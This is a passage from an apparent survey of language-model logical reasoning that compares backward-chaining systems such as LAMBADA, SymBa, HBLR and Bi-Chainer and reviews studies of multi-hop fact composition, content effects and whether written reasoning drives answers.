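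Real searches can take longer detours. In one that Kazemi and colleagues print, the goal is the statement "Dave is not green." The controller first tries a rule that requires Dave to be nice, and the rule it finds for niceness requires him to be green, which contradicts the goal. The loop check compares only exact wording, so it doesn't detect the contradiction, and the search continues to the depth limit. A second rule then leads to the disproof. Dave is white and young, so he is kind, therefore cold, therefore blue, and therefore green.

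### Results with PaLM

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, against chain of thought and Selection-Inference on the same model. They used the first 1,000 test problems from each depth of open-world ProofWriter. At depth 5, with "Unknown" among the possible answers, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain of thought's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's.

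On the five-step PrOntoQA problems, LAMBADA beat chain of thought by 37% and Selection-Inference by 113%. Selection-Inference did worse on these problems than always giving the more common answer would have. On the reworded theories of ParaRules, LAMBADA beat chain of thought by 43%. Its accuracy on ProofWriter barely changed when Kazemi and colleagues replaced the names, adjectives, verbs and sentence patterns with ones absent from the worked examples.

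LAMBADA made 3.8 times fewer calls to the model than Selection-Inference at depth 1 and 11.8 times fewer at depth 5. It still made many more calls than chain of thought, which needs only one.

When the four modules were tested separately on about 100 cases each, rule selection was the least accurate and goal decomposition the second least. Sign agreement was almost perfect. The fact check was right 94% of the time when the model could pick one fact and nearly always when it could pick two. The rule-selection test was strict because the model had to find every matching rule, whereas a search can still succeed after missing a rule if another one leads to a proof.

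Rule selection and the fact check got much worse with a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but goal decomposition and sign agreement did not. The first two modules compare a goal with a whole list, while the other two deal with one rule at a time. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that a small model may need the list broken up further, and that a stronger one could use fewer, larger steps.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

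Chain of thought was competitive with LAMBADA on a version of ProofWriter without the "Unknown" problems, and its accuracy hardly fell as the proofs got longer. To find out why, Kazemi and colleagues read its proofs for 50 depth-5 problems that it had answered correctly. Only 14 of the proofs (28%) were correct. In 24, the model had invented a fact or rule. In others, it ignored one of a rule's conditions or drew a conclusion that did not follow. Most of LAMBADA's proofs were correct in a similar check.

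In one failed proof, the model correctly concluded that the bear likes the cow, but wrongly cited this as a given fact instead of deriving it. The statement can be proved in two steps. The dog is young and blue, so it likes the bear, and because something blue likes the bear, the bear likes the cow. In another case, the model used the rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel, which was neither in the theory nor derivable from it.

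Patterns in the dataset make such lucky answers easier. Without the "Unknown" problems, a goal that contains "not" is usually false and one without it is usually true. In 9.2% of the problems that need at least one rule, the goal matches the conclusion of some rule word for word, and the goal is true in 98.9% of these. A model can use such patterns to answer well without proving anything. Scoring only the answers can therefore hide many invalid chains, and here it hid most of them.

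*Bi-Chainer* (Liu, He and Song, 2024) repeated the exercise with GPT-4 on the version that includes "Unknown", using 50 correctly answered problems for each method. GPT-4 invented much less than the weaker model, but its chain-of-thought proofs were correct in only 68% of cases, compared with 78% for Selection-Inference and 94% for LAMBADA.

### Why a growing store makes forward search harder

A forward system stores each conclusion it draws, so a theory that starts with $|\mathcal{C}|$ facts and rules has $|\mathcal{C}| + k - 1$ statements when the system makes its $k$-th inference. The system also has to choose statements that together yield a conclusion. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with seven facts about Anne, including that she is cold, kind, green and round, and five rules that each say people with two given qualities are white. The 21 pairs of facts can each be combined with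 any of the five rules, and only three of the 105 combinations yield a conclusion. A backward search for "Anne is white" takes the rules one at a time and looks up their conditions. In the order printed, the first two rules fail on their second condition and the third succeeds, after six lookups.

To measure the effect, Kazemi and colleagues took five-step PrOntoQA problems that were provable but that Selection-Inference had failed to prove. They counted how often each successive inference belonged to the correct proof and found that the share fell from the early inferences to the late ones. Later inferences should be easier if the system is closing in on the goal. The decline is consistent with a larger store being harder to search, but it doesn't establish that as the cause, because a bad early inference can also cause later ones to go wrong and the sample contains only failures.

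Selection-Inference also repeated inferences. On ProofWriter problems where it missed an existing proof, all five of its inferences were different only 29% of the time, and it drew the same inference five times in 7% of cases.

Backward search can also grow exponentially. If every goal matches two rules and every rule has two conditions, each level multiplies the number of sub-goals by four, reaching 1,024 after five levels. Backward search has the advantage when few rules lead to any one conclusion, as in most of these test sets.

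The advantage also looks smaller in Liu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4. Their own system beat Selection-Inference by 8.9% and LAMBADA by 6.3% on depth-5 ProofWriter, so LAMBADA was only about 2% ahead of Selection-Inference, compared with 56% on PaLM. The number of calls was also much closer, at roughly 16 per problem for LAMBADA and 19 for Selection-Inference. Some of the difference from the PaLM results may come from how each group implemented the rival systems. But narrowing the choice of premises through search also helps less when the model is better at choosing them, and LogicTree's high scores suggest that a forward system can do well if it is guided.

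### Writing a proof backward

The direction of reasoning does not seem to be all that matters. Kazemi and colleagues tried ordinary chain of thought with worked examples that began with the goal and argued back to the facts. Answer accuracy was about the same as with forward examples, slightly better without the "Unknown" problems and slightly worse with them, but the proofs were substantially worse.

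Kazemi and colleagues conclude that backward reasoning works because of the separate modules, and they suspect the backward version relied even more on patterns in the data. The Charlie example suggests another reason. A model that writes a backward proof in one go has to choose Rule 1 or Rule 2 before it is clear which one the facts support. LAMBADA can try Rule 1, fail and go back, whereas a model that has already written down Rule 1 may invent the fact that Charlie is rough.

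### What backward search gives up

A backward search needs a statement to prove, so LAMBADA can test "Fiona is red" but cannot answer "What colour is Fiona?" unless someone lists the candidate colours and runs it on each. These repeated runs require more model calls. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions with five options each, Liu and colleagues found that LAMBADA needed about 38 calls per question and Selection-Inference about 30, whereas on ProofWriter LAMBADA needed fewer calls than Selection-Inference.

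LAMBADA also assumes that the input contains every rule and that all the rules fit in the prompt. It would return "unknown" for the hospital's paperclip because a premise is missing, whereas Entailer could recall that premise.

LAMBADA uses only modus ponens, so it cannot argue by contradiction or split a problem into cases. Each language-model call depends on the result of the previous one, so the controller cannot run the calls in parallel, which makes the search slow.

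### Putting a solver in charge

LAMBADA checks each condition of a rule separately, which can produce an invalid proof. Suppose the rule is "If someone is young and round, Charlie is cold", and that Alan is young and Bob is round, but neither is both. LAMBADA checks whether someone is young and finds Alan, checks whether someone is round and finds Bob, and concludes that Charlie is cold. It cannot require that the same person meet both conditions.

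Lee and Hwang (2024) make this criticism in *SymBa* and replace LAMBADA's control program with a symbolic solver. The solver uses SLD resolution, a backward-chaining procedure from 1974 that underlies Prolog. It writes the rule's conditions with a shared variable, as "X is young" and "X is round", so once it has matched X to Alan, it has to prove that Alan is round. If that fails, it backtracks and looks for another young person.

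The solver starts with an empty database and calls the model only when it gets stuck. Suppose the text says that Alan is young and that all young people are cold, and the goal is `is(alan, cold)`. The solver gets stuck immediately, so the model searches the text for a relevant fact or rule, finds the sentence about young people, and translates it into `is(X, cold) :- is(X, young)`. A program checks that the translation is well formed and that its conclusion matches the goal. The solver adds the rule to its database and tries again. It gets stuck on `is(alan, young)`, calls the model again for that fact, and then completes the proof.

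Lee and Hwang compared the systems on models including GPT-4 Turbo. Their tests included a true-or-false version of CLUTRR, the family puzzles, and GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

| Answer accuracy | Chain of thought | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| ParaRules | 60.5% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
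| CLUTRR | 84.5% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
| GSM8k | 94.2% | 0% | 63.8% |

LAMBADA scores zero on arithmetic because it cannot pass a number back up to the goal. In one problem, it derives that James runs nine 60-metre sprints a week but has no step for multiplying the two numbers. Its 73.8% on CLUTRR also overstates how well it reasons. In one case, it tried to prove that Danielle is Harry's niece by showing that Danielle is Dale's daughter and that Harry is Kenneth's brother, then marked the goal as proved although nothing connected the two facts. Lee and Hwang found its proofs reliable only when they involved at most one intermediate relative.

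Disabling parts of the paper's own solver confirmed the cause. Accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 84.3% to 68.3% when the solver no longer carried a variable's value from one condition to the next, and to 69.8% when it could no longer backtrack.

There are reasons to be cautious about SymBa's lead on ProofWriter. On problems whose proofs involve a negation, Lee and Hwang report 4.7% for LAMBADA and 72.2% for SymBa, but on provable problems without negation, LAMBADA was ahead, with 73.2% against 59.6%. LAMBADA's low score on negation may be partly due to the data. Lee and Hwang used the closed-world version, where "Charlie is not rough" holds if nothing proves that he is rough. Kazemi and colleagues designed LAMBADA for the open-world version, where the same sub-goal is "unknown". Also, LAMBADA's scores on the separate groups of problems average about 62%, not the reported 69.7%, so at least one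 of these figures must be wrong.

SymBa's cost saving over LAMBADA is less open to doubt. For 300 ProofWriter problems, LAMBADA used 6.6 million tokens, took 24 hours and cost $222, while SymBa used 880,000 tokens, took just over an hour and cost $27. Chain of thought was cheaper than both, at $8.

A solver makes only valid inferences, but its proof can still be wrong if the statements it receives are false. In early trials, Lee and Hwang found that the model often wrote a statement that suited the goal but did not appear in the text. Backward search makes this error more likely because the model is given the goal that the solver is trying to prove. Selection-Inference withholds the question from its inference call to prevent this. SymBa's automatic check does not catch invented rules, since they can match the goal perfectly, so Lee and Hwang added worked examples in which the correct response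 is that no rule applies. Without these examples in the search prompt, accuracy on a set of problems about birds and electrical circuits fell by almost 30 points.

The model also missed rules that were in the text. It found 92% of the relevant ProofWriter rules that name a particular individual or thing, but only 51% of general ones such as "If someone is red then they are round". This may be because general rules share fewer words with the goal. As in LAMBADA, finding the right rule is harder for the model than applying it.

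### Translating part of the text

SymBa translates every statement it uses into logic, which works well for formulaic English. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often GPT-4's translations let a solver reach the right answer. The rate was 90.5% on PrOntoQA, 73.8% on FOLIO (whose problems experts wrote in natural language), and 43.0% on AR-LSAT.

The HBLR system translates into logic only the sentences it can handle with confidence. A first filter passes sentences with an obvious logical form, such as "if" and "then" sentences. The model translates these and compares each formula with the original, and the sentence reverts to English if the model is unsure. On average, about 16% of the text stayed in English, with 37% on AR-LSAT and under 3% on a set of simple ordering puzzles. The mixture beat a version that left everything in English by 7.2 points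 and a version that translated everything by 4.7, although full translation did slightly better on the very regular PrOntoQA.

In HBLR, the language model chains backward itself, without a solver. It takes the hypothesis, works out what would support it, and makes that the next hypothesis, until a premise confirms or contradicts it or the model reaches the step limit. In a further call, the model reviews the reasoning and rewrites faulty steps. With GPT-4, HBLR answered 89.4% of ProofWriter problems and 84.2% of FOLIO problems correctly, compared with 68.1% and 72.4% for chain of thought.

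When Li and colleagues replaced HBLR's backward reasoning with a forward chain of thought and kept the review, accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average and by 8.2 on ProofWriter. The two versions differ in more than direction, because HBLR reasons in repeated steps and the forward version doesn't. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the failure of backward chain of thought on PaLM.

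The method risks a logical error because it starts by assuming that the hypothesis is true. A proof needs a premise from which the hypothesis follows. If the model instead derives a consequence of the hypothesis and finds it among the premises, it has not proved the hypothesis. For example, if all quiet people are young, the fact that Charlie is young does not prove that he is quiet. Li and colleagues measured how many answers were right and how much of the reasoning was needed to reach them, but neither measure shows how often this error occurs. HBLR's lead over chain of thought also narrows with a stronger model. On DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, chain of thought came second overall and trailed HBLR on PrOntoQA by only 0.15 points.

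### Searching from both ends

Bi-Chainer, Liu and colleagues' system, switches direction whenever it has too many ways to continue. It works forward from the facts that concern the goal until a step produces several different conclusions. It then works backward from the goal, with those conclusions already in the store, until it again has several ways to continue.

In one of the paper's examples, the goal is "The cow chases the cow". The cow is blue and chases the lion, and the model infers from this that it chases the tiger and is rough. With two conclusions to choose between, the controller switches to working backward from the goal. Two rules could establish the goal. One requires the cow to like the tiger, and the other requires the cow to be rough and the tiger to see the bear. The forward search has already shown that the cow is rough, and the theory states that the tiger sees the bear,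 so the controller picks the second rule and completes the proof.

Liu and colleagues say LAMBADA fails on this problem because it prefers short rules, which can make it try the wrong rule first. But the algorithm, as Kazemi and colleagues describe it, tries the longer rule if the shorter one fails. A bad order should therefore add unnecessary calls without changing the answer, unless a module makes a mistake.

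With GPT-4, 98% of Bi-Chainer's correct answers on depth-5 ProofWriter had a correct proof, compared with 94% of LAMBADA's, a difference of two proofs in samples of 50. On 200 ParaRules problems, Bi-Chainer answered 72.0% correctly with 11.8 calls per problem, compared with 67.5% and 13.6 calls for LAMBADA and 65.5% and 18.2 calls for Selection-Inference. On AR-LSAT, Bi-Chainer did 8.5% better than chain of thought, while LAMBADA and Selection-Inference both did worse than chain of thought. Rule selection was the least accurate of Bi-Chainer's six modules.

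## Combining a recalled fact with a given one in a single step

Suppose a user states that mammals have belly buttons and asks whether a whale has one. The model has to recall from its training that a whale is a mammal and combine that fact with the user's rule. If it answers without writing the recalled fact down, there is no controller and no chain to inspect. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to make such inferences and measured how often it got them right.

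### The whale's belly button

The model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook, fine-tuned to judge whether a hypothesis is true given a short list of statements. A program generated the examples from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of everyday facts and word meanings. It took a category fact ("A whale is a mammal") and a property of the category ("A mammal has a belly button"), and derived the hypothesis "A whale has a belly button". It then added four distractors, including that a fish does not have a belly button and that a whale is not a fish. It used the distractors to make false hypotheses, such as "A salmon has a belly button", which is false because a salmon is a fish.

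Talmor and colleagues deleted the category facts from half of the 30,906 training examples, so that the model had to recall them. A model trained without these deletions answered "false" whenever a category fact was missing, which amounts to the closed-world assumption. The test questions used subjects and objects that did not occur in the training examples.

They tested three models, supplying neither of the necessary premises, only the rule about the category, or both:

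| Model and training | Neither premise | Rule only | Both premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on these examples | 65.2% | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on two other datasets | 65.4% | 79.1% | 98.4% |
| ESIM, an older kind of network, trained on these examples | 61.3% | 76.1% | 79.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the first column shows that RoBERTa could answer some questions without any premises. Giving it the rule raised its score by 23.6 points, although it still had to recall the category.

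The model in the second row was not trained to combine the two kinds of premise. Talmor and colleagues trained it on general-knowledge questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?" and, separately, on RuleTaker problems, which supply everything the answer requires. It still gained almost 14 points from the rule. The third row calls for some caution about what the model is doing, because ESIM gained about as much with no language-model pretraining, only word vectors that place related words close together. When the statements include one rule about mammals and another about fish, a model can sometimes answer correctly by picking whichever category is closer to "whale".

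### When the model lacks the fact

Talmor and colleagues also asked the model about the category facts on their own, to find out whether its errors came from missing knowledge. When it judged both correctly, for example by accepting that a whale is a mammal and rejecting that it is a fish, it answered 99.7% of the main questions correctly. Accuracy was 70.0% when it judged only one correctly and 13.0% when it got both wrong.

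The last figure is the most informative because it is far below chance. A model that ignored its stored categories would be right about half the time. A model that wrongly classifies a whale as a fish, and applies the supplied rules correctly, will conclude that whales have no belly button. The error is in the premise rather than the reasoning, but the user can't tell which because the model outputs only "false".

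Talmor and colleagues then wrote the correct category facts into the input in the 17% of cases where the model had them wrong. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. A rise is unsurprising, since the model was nearly perfect whenever it had both premises. Because correcting only these cases removed most of the errors, the errors must have been concentrated in them.

The model may answer questions about whales and belly buttons from what it has already learned, without using the given rule. A second test set therefore used invented properties, such as whether a toucan belongs to "group-1", with rules that depended on familiar traits such as having wings. No model could answer these questions without the rules. Overall accuracy was lower, at 76.9%, but it again depended on the recalled facts. It was 95.0% when they all supported the right answer and 7.1% when they all supported the wrong one.

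Recall was a bigger obstacle when the facts were obscure. In a counting task, the input might say that the Beatles have four members and name two of them, and the model had to judge whether another person was a member. The supplied facts raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 73%, and Talmor and colleagues suspect that the model had never learned many of the less famous names. When the input listed every member, the model only had to count, and it scored 99.7%.

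### Two given facts

RoBERTa had thousands of practice examples. Later studies asked whether general-purpose models can combine two facts without writing out any steps. They usually measure the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of cases in which a model gets both

$$x \to f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \to g(f(x))$$

right but gets $x \to g(f(x))$ wrong. If $x$ is the film *Jaws*, $f$ gives its director and $g$ gives a person's year of birth, the model can name the director and knows when he was born, but can't say when the director of *Jaws* was born. Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022 in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and it persists in newer ones such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

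Its size depends heavily on whether the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, with their reasoning mode off, on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one condition, the prompt stated every fact in the chain, with invented names so that models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen irrelevant chains of the same form. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all answered every two-fact question correctly. All three scored at least 94% with three facts, but with six, the best, Kimi, scored only 29%.

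Smaller models that haven't been fine-tuned can fail to combine even two facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them before any fine-tuning. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Only the largest models with the standard transformer design reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. They reached about 50%, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text. Talmor and colleagues trained a much smaller model on two-premise yes-or-no questions, and it then scored 99.7% on questions of that kind. The failures therefore seem more likely to come from too little training on such questions than from model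 size, and Allen-Zhu accordingly recommends adding such examples early in pretraining.

Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links and asked for any node exactly two links from a starting point, the models succeeded only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following one chain because the model also has to rule out nodes directly linked to the start.

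### Two recalled facts

When the models in *ImplicitHop* had to recall every fact, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-fact questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. Detkov and colleagues used only chains whose individual facts the model had already answered correctly, so not knowing the facts doesn't explain the drop.

Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same training text, a model can link them without recalling the year. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. Detkov and colleagues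 used a weaker filter, dropping chains in which Wikidata directly links facts that should be two steps apart. Training text can still link such facts when Wikidata does not, since a web page about *Jaws* may mention when its director was born.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoid the problem by using invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To demonstrate the task, the training also included two-fact questions with answers for 450 such triplets of person, spouse and city. For the other 243 triplets, the models learned only the separate facts. They recalled these facts perfectly, and they usually answered the two-fact questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they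 had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born immediately, without writing out that step, they did no better than chance.

The models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They could also combine one invented fact with one real one. After fine-tuning on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could sometimes correctly answer when her favourite language was released. It averaged about 20% on such questions, well above chance, although it recalled the real-world fact about 65% of the time. This resembles the whale question, except that both facts were in the model's weights rather than one being in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues say they cannot explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts.

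### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Two studies from 2026 trace the failure to what the model was trained to do. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on them from scratch. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, about only some of them. The models typically answered well over 90% of single-fact questions correctly. After training with combined facts, the best GPT-2 version correctly answered 76% of new two-fact questions about the people whose combined facts had appeared in training, but no version exceeded 2% on questions about the others.

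The wording of the combined facts made a large difference. Examples that named the friend, used by themselves, left accuracy at 2%, so seeing the intermediate step written out in training doesn't teach a model to do it silently. Examples that left the friend unnamed raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the internal workings of a small, eight-layer transformer trained on symbols instead of words. It learned all the individual facts and some two-fact combinations. It could then make new combinations if the second fact had appeared in combinations during training, even if the first had not. It failed when it had seen the second fact only on its own, however long it was trained.

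The order of the layers explains this. By the fifth layer, the network has identified the intermediate entity, here the friend, so the upper layers have to look up a fact about that friend. But when the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up facts that appear only in isolation. Balesni and colleagues had similarly proposed that a network learns to represent the intermediate entity as an output and can't easily reuse it as an input.

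Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the data through the same layers a second time, so that once the network finds the friend, the result goes back to the layers that can look up facts about people. With this change, the network handled all four kinds of combination. Chain of thought and a controller both do much the same thing by writing down the friend's name and feeding it back as text. All these experiments used small models or artificial facts, so they may not explain every failure of a large model, but they do explain why a model can learn two facts and still be unable to use one after the other.

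### One given, one recalled, and a disagreement

The whale question is easier than most because the user's rule matches what the model has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives a harder example. If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer "Italy", the model has to set aside the learned fact that Paris is in France but still use the learned fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An instruction to ignore all background knowledge would exclude the second fact too.

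Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) one premise per prompt and asked whether one event causes another, so guessing scores 50%.

| The supplied premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model has learned | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
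| Contradicts what the model has learned | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and near perfect for GPT-5 |

The second row is the closest recent counterpart to *Leap-Of-Thought*, and the result is poor for models so much more capable than RoBERTa. Training again helped: fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but barely helped when the premise contradicted what the model had learned. GPT-5 reasons at length in writing before it answers, and that did not solve the problem either.

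Some of the questions have no clear answer, which weakens the evidence. Larger deserts might give cacti more room, but a sensible person could also say that excessive rain is bad for a cactus. The "correct" answer is debatable under the loose sense of entailment, and a low score partly reflects answers that reject a far-fetched story. The Eiffel Tower question provides better evidence because its answer follows strictly. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so its scores don't show how the latest models perform.

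Yamin and colleagues describe two opposite errors. A model may ignore the premise and answer from memory, or it may rely so heavily on the premise that it fails to recall a fact it needs. They suspect that training models to be factual encourages the first error. According to *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), earlier research found that larger models often answer from stored knowledge when the context contradicts it, though this varies with how coherent and reliable the context seems.

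A model can also favour given statements over recalled facts, as Talmor and colleagues' counting model did by accepting whatever the input said. If the list of Beatles included Mick Jagger, the model counted him, and once it had four names it rejected any further member. Its training had rewarded close attention to the supplied statements and had never penalised it for accepting a false one.

Suppose a notice in the hospital says that all paperclips on the ward are plastic. A model that ignores the notice will keep them out of the scanner room because paperclips are usually steel. This mistake is harmless, but ignoring the notice would be dangerous if it warned that a batch of clips that look plastic had steel cores.

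### Believable conclusions

A conflict can also arise over the conclusion, when it follows from the premises but is hard to believe, or is true but doesn't follow. Psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe and reject those whose conclusions they don't. Such influences of subject matter on logical judgement are called content effects. Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show them too, when judging syllogisms and in other reasoning tasks. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several later studies with similar results, one of which extended the finding to a range of inference rules in propositional logic.

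The effect has become small in the best models but not in all. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. In one syllogism, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because it would equally prove that anything that needs oil has an engine. In another, the premises are that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and the conclusion is that whales walk. That argument is valid, but its conclusion is false.

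Poddar and colleagues found that models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate on arguments where logic and belief agree than on arguments where they conflict. The gap was under 2 points for the strongest models and reached 46.9 points for the weakest.

The exact figures are less reliable than this spread because half of the syllogisms used made-up words ("All blargs are zimons"), and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs therefore went into the group where logic and belief conflict, though nobody has beliefs about blargs. Those items come closer to measuring a model's difficulty with unfamiliar words.

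A 2026 competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, made freedom from content effects part of the goal. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, gives the scoring formula:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})},$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability sways a system's judgements. With no content effect, the score equals accuracy. A content effect of 1 divides it by about 1.7. The 960 syllogisms are balanced between valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable, so a system can't do well by accepting whatever sounds true.

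Content effects matter because the controller relies on the model to judge whether a conclusion follows. If the conclusion is believable, the model may approve an invalid step, and the reader will have little reason to check it. If the conclusion is unbelievable, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Italy", the model may reject a valid step. It can make either error even when it has been given every premise it needs.

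### When the written reasoning is idle

Asking the model to write out its reasoning may not reveal the premises it used. It might write "Mammals have belly buttons. A whale is a mammal. So a whale has a belly button." This chain is valid, but it may have had no influence on the answer. Talmor and colleagues' model got 65.2% of the answers right with neither premise, so for some questions a model can recall the conclusion directly.

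Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, propose that models depend on their written reasoning mainly when they can't recall the answer. To test this, they compared languages. Models learn from far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they know less when answering in Yoruba. If the hypothesis is right, models should depend more on their written reasoning in Yoruba than in English, but only for questions of knowledge, because problems such as algebra need working out in any language.

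They put the same multiple-choice questions to four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in eight languages. Half of the eight subjects, such as world religions and professional medicine, depended on knowledge, and the other half, such as formal logic, on reasoning. After a model had written its reasoning $c$ and given the answer $a$ to a question $x$, they altered the reasoning to $c'$ and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability,

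$$\Delta \log p = \log P(a \mid x; c) - \log P(a \mid x; c').$$

The simplest alteration replaced one word with its opposite, such as "from" with "to". The answer's probability should then drop if the answer depends on the reasoning, but hardly change if the model is answering from memory.

On the knowledge questions, the changed word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues also looked at questions that a model had answered in a usable form in both languages. For knowledge questions, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. The difference was much smaller for reasoning questions, at 73 and 40 times. Replacing the whole chain with dots gave a similar contrast between the two kinds of question.

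The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Only 35% of the outputs in Yoruba were usable, compared with 97% in English, so the usable answers may not be typical. If a model relies more on its written reasoning when its memory is weak, then within a single language its less confident answers should depend more on that reasoning, but they did not. Models were less confident overall in the languages where they relied more on reasoning, but confidence explained only part of the difference in reliance. The hypothesis therefore describes differences between languages better than it predicts which individual answers depend on the written reasoning.

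The 4% figure is still a reason for caution when reading a chain of thought in English on a factual subject. A reader may correct a false premise in it and find that the answer stays the same. The reasoning may also look impeccable even though the answer would have been the same without it. Creswell and Shanahan use a test with the wrong context to check for the same weakness in the use of given premises.

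### Writing the recalled fact down first

A controller can retrieve the recalled fact in one call and use it in another. The first call prompts the model for the kind of animal a whale is. The second supplies "A whale is a mammal" and "Mammals have belly buttons", and prompts the model for what follows. The recalled fact is now in the prompt, so the model has two given premises to combine.

This should help because models are much better at combining facts that are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, models scored 100% on combining two facts when both were in the prompt and 37–64% when they were not both there, although Detkov and colleagues supplied the facts in the prompt rather than having the model recall them first. Balesni and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their fine-tuned models were at chance when they had to answer immediately, but the same models did well once they had written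 down the spouse's name.

Chain of thought has that benefit too, but making a separate call for each step also lets the controller choose what the model is given. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-fact questions despite answering both parts correctly. It describes a version with three calls. The first call asks only for the intermediate entity. The second puts that entity into the remaining question, and the third gives the model both questions and both answers and asks for the final answer. Because the third call brings back the original question, the model could again answer from memory. Selection-Inference limits this by keeping the question out of its inference call.

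The controller can also check the recalled fact before using it. If the model writes "A whale is a fish", a person or a second program can correct it, as Talmor and colleagues did when they raised accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%. They already had the right answers, which a controller usually does not, but it can still compare the recalled fact with the given ones without outside help. If a given fact is that Paris is in Italy and the model recalls "Paris is in France", a program can discard the recalled statement and keep "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". When a model answers in a single step, the controller cannot see that choice.

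A model can state the facts it needs and still fail to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) separates two reasons a model may fail a question such as whether the telephone or flight came first. It may not reliably know the dates, or it may know both but be unable to compare them. Some errors remained even when a model reliably knew each fact and had already stated it. Training on questions of one length removed most of these errors at that length but helped only weakly with slightly longer or shorter questions. A controller can limit each inference to two premises, however long the whole argument is. The models in *ImplicitHop* made no mistakes when combining two given facts.

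## Backward chaining through recalled premises

Entailer's controller chains backward from a possible answer and can take several steps. Entailer recalls a fact in one model call and uses it in another, and the input doesn't have to contain any facts. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, the model made only one inference and never wrote down the fact it recalled.

### Proposing premises and checking them

Tafjord and colleagues first turn each possible answer into a statement to prove, which they call a hypothesis. If the question is what a magnet will stick to, the option "a belt buckle" becomes "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle". A true-or-false question gives two hypotheses, the statement and its negation. For an open-ended question, a separate question-answering system called Macaw generates the possible answers.

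A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters then does three jobs:

- Given a hypothesis $H$, it writes a set of premises $P$ that might entail it.
- Given one statement, it returns a direct score $s_d$ between 0 and 1 for whether the statement is true.
- Given $P$ and $H$ together, it returns an entailment score $s_e$ for whether $H$ follows from $P$, whether or not the premises are true.

In self-querying, a model scores the premises and steps it has just written. Tafjord and colleagues say a model "believes" a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true, which here means a direct score above 0.5.

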